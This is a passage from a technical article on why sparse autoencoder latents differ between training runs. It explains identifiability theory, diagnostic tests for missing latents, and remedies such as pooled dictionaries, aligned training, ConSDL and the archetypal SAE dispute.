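The decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because any two of them point in different directions but the third is a combination of the first two. The condition holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, where the point (3, 4) has two codes: 5 times (0.6, 0.8), or 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1).

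In m dimensions, any m + 1 vectors include one that is a linear combination of the others. The spark therefore cannot exceed m + 1, and the theory requires k to be at most half of m. Most SAEs stay far below this limit, but one experiment reached it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64, 128 and 256 on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. At k = 64, 64% of the latents had a match in both other runs, but at k = 256 only 3.4% did. This drop fits the theory, but 69% of the latents were dead at k = 256. About 16% of the live ones recurred, so dead latents explain only part of the drop.

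The spark condition makes the codes unique for a given dictionary, whereas a rerun learns the dictionary too. A theorem by Hillar and Sommer, which Song and colleagues adapt to SAEs, covers that case. For F latents and sparsity k, it guarantees that a certain set of

n = k × C(F, k)²

k-sparse codes exists, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. Suppose two dictionaries A and A′ both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce, with k-sparse codes, the data that this set generates. Then

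A′ = A P D

where P reorders the columns and D rescales them. The two runs have found the same components, and they differ only in numbering and scale. This is identifiability in its strict sense.

Song and colleagues list what a TopK SAE needs for the theorem to apply.

| Condition | Can one check it on a real network? |
|---|---|
| At most k latents are active | Yes, TopK enforces it |
| Reconstruction error is close to zero | Yes, by measuring it |
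| Encoding the reconstruction of a k-sparse code returns that code | Approximately, on a sample of codes |
| The data include the required set of codes | No, because it depends on how the activations arise |

The round trip in the third row implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one code for each input and so could not recover two different codes from the same reconstruction.

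Real SAEs don't meet the second condition either. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 described earlier left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The condition in the last row would require about 10^133 codes for an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 20, but Song and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens. They therefore treat high agreement on language models as empirical evidence of consistency, not as a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the unique solution.

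Their artificial test with 16 directions in 8 dimensions suggests that far fewer codes can be enough. They generated 50,000 points, each a mixture of three directions, while the theorem would require 940,800 codes. TopK SAEs still scored 0.97. Standard SAEs (ReLU with an L1 penalty) reached 0.72 during training but ended at 0.63, about chance level.

Song and colleagues also show that agreement between runs rises and falls with recovery of the ground truth, and they propose measuring agreement instead when the ground truth is unknown. The TopK curves support this well. The standard SAEs add little evidence, since both of their scores ended near chance.

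The gap between 0.97 and 0.63 may come from the sign of the activations rather than from TopK. The activations in this test came from a bell curve, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent can add its direction but never subtract it, so a standard SAE would need 32 latents for 16 directions, and it had 16. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the scores with the largest absolute size, along with their signs. If the trained TopK SAEs did the same, they didn't have this limitation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports a similar effect on artificial data with signed activations. The mean cosine between two runs was 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE, which allows only positive activations, and 0.94 when negative activations were also allowed.

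### The same dictionary with different activations

Two runs can also learn similar dictionaries but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries have two encoders that reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Matched decoder vectors had a mean cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active latents on the same token had a Jaccard index of 0.40, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. The texts that activate a latent could therefore differ from those that activate its counterpart in another run.

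This happens when latents that are active together point in similar directions. Suppose two unit-length decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.9. Moving one unit of activation from one latent to the other changes the code by (1, −1), which has a squared length of 2, but changes the reconstruction by a squared length of only 0.2. The loss is therefore nearly the same for both codes. If the vectors were at right angles, the squared change in the reconstruction would also be 2.

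Nelson and colleagues turn this into a condition. Take the latents that are active on either of two inputs, and let D_S hold their decoder vectors. For every code z on these latents and some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖D_S z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In the example with a cosine of 0.9, δ would have to be 0.9. The classical form of this condition covers every possible combination of latents, which is too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, so one can estimate it on a trained SAE. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it and reconstruct well, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of latents, then the SAEs' dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, with differences that go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

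They then changed the SAE step by step to meet the condition. The full set of changes gave almost perfect agreement between runs on artificial data (0.999 for the dictionary and 0.997 for the active latents), but the results on Pythia-160M were mixed.

| Version of the SAE | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
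| With a penalty for violating the condition as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With an encoder that works in five steps as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The version with the best reconstruction agrees least. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for the more elaborate encoder.

To test whether the encoders caused the differences between runs, they computed new codes from the finished dictionaries with *orthogonal matching pursuit*, an algorithm that picks latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best explains what is left of the input. If these codes agree between runs and the encoders' codes don't, the encoders cause the disagreement. This was the case on artificial data with negative activations allowed, where the overlap was 0.91 for the algorithm and 0.49 for the encoders. On Pythia-160M the algorithm's codes overlapped less than the encoders'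 (0.40 against 0.63), so the dictionaries themselves allow more than one code.

### One plane, two pairs of axes

Sometimes the directions learned in two runs span the same space, but no single direction appears in both. Suppose a network represents something in a plane. Run A learns the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two vectors in each pair are at right angles, and either pair can rebuild any point in the plane. The point (1, 2) is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) in run A and 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6) in run B.

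One-to-one matching pairs each axis of run A with an axis of run B at a cosine of 0.6, so neither of run A's latents counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. But run A's (1, 0) lies entirely in the plane spanned by run B's two vectors, since its squared cosines with them, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. A *subspace*, such as this plane, contains every linear combination of its vectors. Here the subspace recurs even though the components don't. If most points lay along one pair of axes, sparsity would favour that pair, because each of those points would need one active latent instead of two. If the points are spread evenly over the plane, nothing favours either pair.

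For a real latent that has no match, the same calculation gives the share of its squared length that lies in the span of its ten nearest latents in the other run. The ten nearest of 16,384 unrelated latents in 768 dimensions would cover roughly 16%, so only a much higher share suggests a shared subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces among the unstable latents of their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions these latents occupy, using the *effective rank*, which would be 3 for vectors spread evenly over three dimensions. The effective rank was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The unstable latents are "low-rank" only relative to the stable ones, since 65% is still about 500 dimensions.

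They then took the leading directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how well these accounted for the unstable latents in another. These directions did almost as well as the other run's own leading directions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 500 unrelated directions would cover 65% of any vector's squared length, so the comparison is most informative when it uses few directions.

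Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell unstable latents from all others by their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. The decoder vectors of unstable latents evidently lie in a similar region in every run.

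Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a case in which they knew the cause, using an artificial dictionary with 80 random directions in 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of at most 3 and fails the condition. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 random directions nearly every time, but latents for the other 20 had a recurrence rate of about 0.25.

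Mixing within the plane can't produce a rate that low on its own, if the usual threshold of 0.7 applied. A latent then has a match in another run if one of that run's latents lies within 46 degrees of it on either side, about a quarter of the circle. A single latent placed at random in the plane would give a rate of 0.25, and three evenly spaced ones would give 0.76. If activations can't be negative, a run needs about three latents to rebuild points all around a plane. Many of the learned latents therefore probably pointed partly out of the plane. The subspaces from different runs overlapped clearly more than random ones, which is a weaker result than finding the plane itself.

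The individual directions were still in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues picked examples with exactly one unstable latent active, subtracted what all the other latents contributed, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres came much closer to the 20 true directions. This worked because they knew how many directions to look for. Putting the corrected directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction. They say the results demonstrate one mechanism that makes latents unstable, but don't show that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real network.

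### Concepts that form a curve

Shared subspaces arise naturally if a concept's activations form a curve or surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. These activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called *manifolds*, which are curved regions with few dimensions. The days of the week formed a cycle. Moving an activation gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday also changed the network's predictions gradually, so the shape affects what the network does.

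An SAE can represent such a region in two ways. It can *capture* the region with a small group of latents that are all active for every day of the week, and their varying strengths give the position. Or it can *tile* the region with latents that are each active on only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs mix the two in practice, which they call *dilution*. In their artificial data with 128 dimensions and 512 latents, capture worked best at about k = 4. At smaller k, unrelated regions had to share latents, and at larger k, many redundant latents were active on each point.

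They also prove that capture succeeds under certain conditions, one of which is that no two decoder vectors are too similar. For a region in a plane, the cosine between any two decoder vectors must be below 1/3. A dictionary with separate latents for "blue" and "blue square" violates this condition.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that instability across seeds "can arise naturally" here, because many different groups of latents and many different tilings describe the same region. But if four or more evenly spaced latents tile a circle in each run, every latent has a match in the other run at a cosine of at least 0.7. With seven latents, which are 51 degrees apart, each has a match at 0.90 even if the second run places its latents exactly halfway between those of the first. The cosine rule would count these latents as recurring although each covers a different stretch of the circle, for example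 the border between two days. Different tilings can explain missing latents only if the regions have more dimensions or the SAE uses very few latents for each.

### Crowded latents recur more

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones. They measured *neighbour crowding* as the mean cosine between a latent's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to be harder to reproduce, as the accounts above suggest, because nearby alternatives would do almost as well.

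Their larger aim was to predict recurrence from a single run. They called a latent stable if both other runs contained a match and unstable if neither did, and left out latents with a match in only one. They then trained a classifier on six statistics. The table shows how well each statistic works alone by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5.

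| Statistic from one run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| How much worse reconstruction gets without the latent, when it is active | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Crowding and the label both come from cosines between decoder vectors, so the link could be an artefact. Lim and colleagues tested this in several ways:

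- They shuffled the stability labels 1,000 times, and the AUROC fell to 0.50.
- They excluded latents active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so that the classifier could not succeed just by spotting dead ones.
- They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence. No latent then had a match above 0.7, and crowding did not predict which latents came closest (0.501).
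- They compared when matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90, against 0.03 or less for the second-best match, and it was highest for the most crowded latents.

The activation check is most useful for testing the shared-subspace explanation. If a crowded latent recurred only because some vector in its neighbourhood was bound to be close, its match would often be active on different tokens. Lim and colleagues conclude that the match is the same latent rather than an arbitrary member of a shared subspace. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.872.

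However, the check covers stable latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues' account is about unstable ones. Lim and colleagues show that when crowded latents recur, the recurrence is real, but this tells us little about why other latents fail to recur. Latents confined to fewer dimensions are also not necessarily crowded. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs have about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,550 stable ones. By the rough formula for random directions, 1,600 vectors spread over 500 dimensions have nearest neighbours at a cosine of about 0.17, the same as 8,550 vectors over 620 dimensions. Unstable latents can therefore share a region and still be isolated within it.

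Another explanation for isolated latents is that training has moved them only a little from their random starting points. Random directions have no close neighbours and no counterparts in other runs. Lim and colleagues also mention that isolated latents may be artefacts of initialisation, and excluding rarely active latents would remove only the most extreme of these. I think there is good evidence that mixing within a subspace is one cause of instability, but nobody has shown how many unstable latents it explains. An experiment could check whether groups of isolated latents that don't recur span the same subspace in every run, and whether they do so more consistently than equally large groups of other latents.

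The classifier can replace a rerun only for a first screening. With an AUROC of 0.869, it still misranks about one in eight pairs of a recurring and a non-recurring latent. The labels are also noisy, because two further runs are weak evidence of whether a single latent recurs. In a check with five runs, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M to predict recurrence did nearly as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself (0.846 against 0.852). On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with each statistic rescaled to GPT-2's own range, and 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. All the runs used the same data order, so it is unknown whether the classifier predicts recurrence under a new order.

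### Solutions that training does not reach

Training may miss the best solution even when there is only one. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated activations from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active at a time on average. In some settings, certain directions were active only when another was, as *lion* occurs only with "starts with L". Plascencia trained 200 standard SAEs, using 20 different sets of starting weights in each of ten settings. An SAE counted as a success if every true direction had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it.

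None of the 200 fits succeeded, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median best cosine was 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for unrelated directions. The share of latents active in the SAEs was also 10 to 28 times the share active in the true codes. In the setting with the highest median, doubling the training raised it only from 0.727 to 0.729, and the usual small-batch training gave 0.739. None of a further 3,300 fits across all 165 planned settings succeeded either.

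Eight active directions in 64 dimensions are well within the spark condition's limit, so a unique solution is plausible in principle. Plascencia attributes the failure to the combination of the objective, the data and the simple encoder, and argues that trained SAEs need not reach the theory's best solution. Starting an SAE at the true directions would test this directly. If it stays there with a lower loss than the other runs, those runs stopped at poor optima. If its loss is no lower, the objective doesn't favour the true directions, and better training wouldn't help.

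For real activations, one can use another run's solution in place of the truth. If a latent from run A is missing in run B, one copies A's weights into a new SAE, trains it on B's data and compares the final loss with B's. A clearly lower loss means B had stopped at a poor optimum. An equal loss means the data give no reason to prefer either solution. In the k-means examples, the same test would lower the loss from 16 to 4 for the rectangle run that found the top and bottom groups, and would leave the loss unchanged for the square.

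Comparing the losses of many seeds is easier but can miss the problem. In the setting whose training curves Plascencia plotted, the 20 runs had almost the same loss throughout training. Keeping the best of 20 random starts did not fix k-means on 25 clusters either.

### Rare concepts and the wrong number of latents

A rare concept gives an SAE few examples to learn from, and an SAE of limited width also gives it disproportionately few latents. Song and colleagues tested this with 800 true directions in ten groups of 80 and an SAE with 80 latents. Each data point used directions from only one group, and the groups became steadily rarer, so that the tenth was a tenth as common as the first. The number of latents a group received grew faster than its frequency, roughly as frequency to the power of 1.34. By that rule, the most common group, which supplies 34% of the data, gets about 36 of the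 80 latents. The rarest group supplies 3.4% of the data and gets fewer than two latents for its 80 directions, so two runs are unlikely to represent the same ones.

More data doesn't help when the SAE has too few latents to represent the rare directions, but it does help when the SAE has enough latents and hasn't trained them fully. Fuller training probably explains part of the large gains that Ghosh and colleagues measured between 5 and 50 million activations. To tell the cases apart, one can retrain at the same width on text that contains the concept much more often. If the latent then appears in every run, the concept was too rare in the original data. Training a wider SAE on the original data shows whether width was the obstacle.

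Song and colleagues also varied the number of latents when all directions were equally common, with k = 8.

| True directions | Latents | Recovery of the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as directions, each direction gets several near-copies. Any of them matches the true direction well, but the copies differ from run to run. The recovery score also averages over only the best 80 latents, while the agreement score averages over all 160. If the 80 latents that recovered the truth agreed at 0.95, the other 80 would only have to average 0.59 to bring overall agreement down to 0.77. Runs can therefore have low agreement even when they find nearly all the correct components.

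With too few latents, both scores fall, and they are probably closer to chance than they look. Song and colleagues report using 20 dimensions in a follow-up with the same numbers of directions and latents, which scored 0.74 and 0.62. In 20 dimensions, an unrelated latent typically has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 directions. Two unrelated dictionaries of 80 latents would agree at about 0.56 under best match and somewhat less under one-to-one matching. So the narrow SAE recovered few individual directions, if any.

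When the true directions are unknown, near-copies within one dictionary are a sign of too many latents. Lim and colleagues found almost none in their SAEs on Pythia-70M, which suggests that these had too few. Splitting and absorption complicate the diagnosis, so it helps to rerun at neighbouring widths and see which latents are active on the tokens where the missing latent was active.

### When there is nothing to find

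A component may also fail to return because the data never contained it, as when a clustering splits a single round cloud of points. You can't tell this from one missing component, because a component lost for any other reason looks the same. You have to compare the whole set of components with a baseline that has no structure, such as the random-weights GPT-2 or M3C's simulated data. If the set does no better than the baseline, there is no point in looking for the cause of one missing component.

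Rotating one dictionary at random, as Lim and colleagues did, takes less compute because it needs no further training, but it has the same limitation as a comparison with random vectors.

### From symptom to test

Several causes can act on one component at once. It is best to test for a poor optimum early, because a run that stopped too soon can produce most of the symptoms of the other causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
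|---|---|---|
| The runs end with clearly different losses | Poor optimum in the worse run | Start a new run from the better run's solution, or improve the choice of starting values |
| Losses are equal, and the nearest components in the other run together span the missing one | Several sets of components for one subspace | Compare the spans of whole groups across runs, with equally large groups of other components as a baseline |
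| The decoder vector recurs, but the latent is active on different inputs | Similar latents that are active together, or a weak encoder | Compute new codes for both dictionaries with a separate algorithm and compare them |
| The component covers few items, and its match improves as the data grow | Too little data or a rare concept | Retrain on data that contain the concept more often |
| Its items move to one broader component or several narrower ones | Different level of detail | Rerun with slightly more and slightly fewer components and follow the items |
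| One run contains several near-copies of a component | Too many components | Reduce the number and check whether agreement rises |
| All matches are close to the chance level | No structure, or a poor optimum in every run | Run the whole procedure on comparable data without structure, and on artificial data with known components |

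## Making runs agree, and what that agreement shows

To make runs agree, researchers either combine several finished runs or change the training so that separate runs produce more similar results. The reported gains are often large, but higher agreement is evidence about the data only if the data produced it. In the best-known dispute, over archetypal SAEs, the agreement came largely from giving every run the same starting dictionary.

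### Keeping the most typical run

For topic models, one remedy is to fit the model many times and keep one fit. Rieger and colleagues keep the *prototype*, the run that agrees best with the others on average. They measure agreement with S-CLOP, which for two runs is the share of topics that pair up.

They chose a prototype from each of 100 batches of LDA runs on the *USA Today* articles and measured how similar the prototypes were to one another. They then repeated this with smaller batches.

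| Runs to choose from | Lowest average similarity | Highest average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 0.796 | 0.877 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| 50 | 0.862 | 0.895 |
| 100 | 0.872 | 0.902 |

Two researchers who each choose from 50 runs could expect to share 43 to 45 of their 50 topics, compared with 40 to 44 if each fits the model once. The low end of the range rises much more than the high end, so the main benefit is protection against an unusual run. Rieger and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs, which is practical for many collections because LDA is quick to fit.

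Prototypes resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary runs. The best one had an average similarity of 0.902 to the other prototypes and 0.877 to the runs in its own batch, so about one in eight of its topics would have no match in an ordinary run.

Rieger and colleagues also considered controlling the random first assignment of words to topics. They expect this to give more stable models, but warn that restricting LDA to a subset of its possible solutions can make the topics harder to interpret.

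### Pooling components from many runs

A prototype contains only one run's topics, so it leaves out anything useful that only the other runs found. Icasso, a program for independent component analysis (which separates mixed signals, such as brain recordings, into their sources), instead clusters the components from all the runs and represents each cluster by its most central member.

In the simplest method in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gadgil, Lin and Lee train several SAEs from different starting weights and average their reconstructions. They prove that the part of the reconstruction error due to differences between the SAEs goes to zero as the number of SAEs grows. The proof holds the training data fixed, so any error that all the SAEs share because of those data remains.

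The theorem is about the reconstruction, so it doesn't imply that ensembling makes the list of latents more consistent. An ensemble of eight SAEs contains the latents of all eight, which makes matches easier to find. If a latent recurs in 30% of single runs, the chance that at least one of eight SAEs contains a match is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. Two ensembles could therefore seem to agree closely when each latent is compared with its best match, even though the individual SAEs are as unstable as before.

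Gerasimov and colleagues reduce the pool to the size of a single SAE:

1. Train several SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds.
2. Go through all their decoder vectors and add each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity to a vector already there is 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each pooled latent recurs across these SAEs.
4. Build a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recur most often, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

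The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the 16,384 latents that recur least often did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. A few source SAEs were enough for stable latents to make up most of the selection, so the method doesn't require 96 runs, but it takes several times as much compute as training one SAE.

On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the pooled version did slightly better at identifying a known concept with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at automatic description (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that switch latents off to remove one concept without disturbing others (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). In the example that Gerasimov and colleagues show, all the selected latents had recurrence rates of about 0.3 or more before the brief training,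 but some had lower rates afterwards. This suggests that directions that rarely recur can still help reconstruction.

### Changing what training rewards

The pooled dictionary uses ordinary SAEs. Other remedies change the training of each SAE so that fewer solutions are equally good.

*Weight regularisation* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests this on TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, with three seeds per setting. Because the decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, the penalty affects only the encoder. The share of live latents that recur under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

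Much of this increase comes from having fewer latents. With k = 40, about 90% of the 16,384 latents collapsed during training, leaving 1,699 alive. The number of recurring latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook, who ran the study, suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one.

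Their ordinary SAEs were also unusually unstable. The average best match between live latents was at most 0.32, not far above the 0.2 expected from unrelated directions. Lim and colleagues, using another version of Pythia-70M, found that 64% of latents had matches in both other runs at k = 64. The SAEs differed in other settings too, but the penalty may have helped partly because the baseline was weak.

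Jedryszek and Crook also tested *steering*, which adds a latent's decoder vector to the network's activations and checks whether the text changes in line with the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the regularised one. These rates leave out latents without a valid description, which were 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularised SAE and none from the ordinary one. Counting those 115 as failures lowers the regularised SAE's rate to 8.0%, which removes most of the improvement.

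Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that many latents have an encoder vector almost at right angles to their decoder vector. Such latents tend to have poor descriptions and seldom match latents in another SAE. Their method forces the inner product of the two vectors to be exactly 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder vector is

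e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) × d

where d is the decoder vector. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), their inner product is 0.6. The formula adds 0.4 × d and gives e = (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with d is 1. Apart from the offsets, a latent with this property responds with a value of 1 to its own decoder vector.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones at most sparsity levels. Almost none of their latents were dead, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. On Gemma, two aligned TopK SAEs matched each other more closely than two standard ones throughout training. Some of the closer match may come from having fewer dead latents, since dead latents lower the average match between runs.

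Another option is to order the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that, like a Matryoshka SAE, requires the first latents to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. This can single out one of several equivalent sets of directions. For example, when two latents can span a plane in many ways, training now favors pointing the first along the direction in which the data vary most. If the data vary equally in every direction of the plane, the choice remains arbitrary.

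Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related type, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work at several values of k. On GPT-2, 72% of its latents were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. Its explained variance was 0.876, compared with 0.892 for TopK. The TopK SAE with k = 32 had lower explained variance than HierarchicalTopK and fewer stable latents.

They also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. This made the latents more stable but substantially reduced explained variance.

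### Replacing the encoder

An SAE's encoder computes all the activations in one step, which can give poor values even when the dictionary is good. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, argue that learning from these poor values makes the dictionaries drift apart. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it repeats the following steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search for non-negative activations z that minimise ½‖x − D z − d‖² + λ Σ z_i, where d is the constant offset.
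2. Keep the latents that are active and recalculate their strengths without the penalty. If the input is 3 times a decoder vector and λ is 0.5, the search returns 2.5 and this step restores it to 3.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty applies when two latents that are active together have very similar decoder vectors.

The experiments compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision networks (CLIP and DINOv2) and two language models (GPT-2 and Pythia-160M), using three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds each. ConSDL's mean cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the six (about 0.71) but only 1.9% above the strongest (about 0.82). The activations of matched latents improved more in agreement, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the strongest. ConSDL's main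 advantage over the best existing methods is therefore that matched latents respond more similarly to the same inputs.

In artificial data with known directions, ConSDL recovered almost all of them in 16 settings, including those with many rare directions where the SAEs failed. Methods and settings with higher agreement between seeds also tended to recover more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionaries. The data were sparse sums of random directions with non-negative strengths, which is exactly the structure ConSDL assumes. Agreement on the real networks was clearly lower.

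Choi and colleagues also tested which parts of ConSDL matter and found that higher agreement can go with a worse dictionary. These are the results for CLIP with 12,288 latents.

| Version | Mean decoder cosine between runs | Near-duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|
| Without strength correction or similarity penalty | 0.84 | 9,270 |
| With strength correction only | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| Full ConSDL | 0.78 | 1 |

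The versions with thousands of duplicates agree best. If two dictionaries contain many copies of the same few directions, one-to-one matching can pair copies with copies, and each pair raises the average. When Choi and colleagues remove the duplicates, the score of the version with only the strength correction falls. A report of high agreement should therefore also state how many latents are near-copies of one another.

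The improved agreement did not make ConSDL clearly better at finding known concepts. When classifiers could use only one or five latents, it was close to the best SAEs and sometimes slightly behind. It also takes longer to train because it runs a search for each input, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on networks with billions of parameters.

### The remedies side by side

These studies measured agreement in different ways, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly.

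| Study and remedy | Tested on | Change in agreement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues, prototype from 50 runs | 7,657 news articles | Lowest average S-CLOP from 0.80 to 0.86 | 50 fits |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, pooled dictionary | GPT-2 | Far fewer unstable latents than TopK | Several SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, HierarchicalTopK | GPT-2 | Stable share from 52% to 72% | Explained variance down by 0.016 |
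| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, weight penalty | Pythia-70M | Strict recurrence among live latents from under 2% to about 35% | About 90% of latents lost |
| Brzozowski and Chung, aligned training | Gemma 2 2B | Dictionaries closer throughout training | Almost none |
| Choi and colleagues, ConSDL | Two vision networks and two language models | Mean decoder cosine about 0.71 to 0.84 | Slower training |

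An independent study that ran all the training methods on one network, with the same width, explained variance and matching rule, would be much more informative than these separate comparisons.

### The archetypal SAE

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restricted the decoder vectors, expecting this to make different runs more alike. An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including in directions where there are no data. In their method, each decoder vector must be a mixture of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), equal weights on the first two give (2, 2), but no mixture points towards (−1, 0).

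Mixing hundreds of millions of activations directly would take too much computation. They therefore group the activations with k-means and mix the 32,000 group centres, which form the rows of a fixed matrix C. A relaxed version also lets each vector move a short distance away from its mixture:

D = W C + Λ, with ‖Λ‖² ≤ δ

Here each decoder vector is a row of D, W contains the mixing weights, and Λ contains the small deviations. Training adjusts only W and Λ.

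On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a mean decoder similarity of 0.927 across four runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and explained almost as much of the variance (89.3% against 89.5%). If the restriction caused the higher similarity, the gain would be one of the largest from any remedy.

However, all the archetypal runs also started from the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random vectors. The published code initialises W to the identity matrix and Λ to zero, so each decoder vector starts as the corresponding centre, and these centres were the same in every archetypal run.

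Brzozowski and Chung removed this advantage in a test on Pythia-160M, giving each archetypal run its own random mixing weights and deviations but the same centres. They measured the average distance, one minus the cosine, from each latent to its closest counterpart in the other run. For the archetypal runs, this distance fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For two ordinary TopK SAEs, it reached about 0.17. The restriction seems to have slowed the runs' convergence, even though they shared the same centres.

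A second experiment switched off the restriction but kept the shared start. The table gives one-to-one distances (lower means more agreement), with the share of variance explained in brackets.

| Version | DINOv2, images of rabbits | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 (0.573) | 0.200 (0.937) |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 (0.542) | 0.170 (0.758) |
| No restriction, shared start | 0.068 (0.570) | 0.112 (0.914) |

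The shared start alone gives the best agreement, and adding the restriction makes both agreement and reconstruction worse. Brzozowski and Chung present the version with only the shared start as two tests, an archetypal SAE without its restriction and a TopK SAE that starts at the centres. They acknowledge that the two perform the same calculations, so the identical results count as one piece of evidence.

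The code shows that the starting dictionaries were identical. There is less evidence that the restriction itself doesn't help. The experiment with random starts covered one layer of one language model with one set of settings, and the vision test used a single class of images. Brzozowski and Chung's archetypal SAEs on DINOv2 explained only 54% of the variance, compared with 89% in Fel and colleagues' experiments, so this was not a replication at the original scale. Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method, aligned training. But Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text either, which agrees with the drop on Pythia-160M.

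The dispute is only about stability. Fel and colleagues also trained SAEs on images that each combined four objects and tested whether single latents could identify the objects. The archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy, against 80% to 83% for the standard ones. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about this advantage. Repeating the test with a TopK SAE that starts at the same centres would show whether the advantage comes from the restriction or from the starting point.

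### Whether the runs could have disagreed

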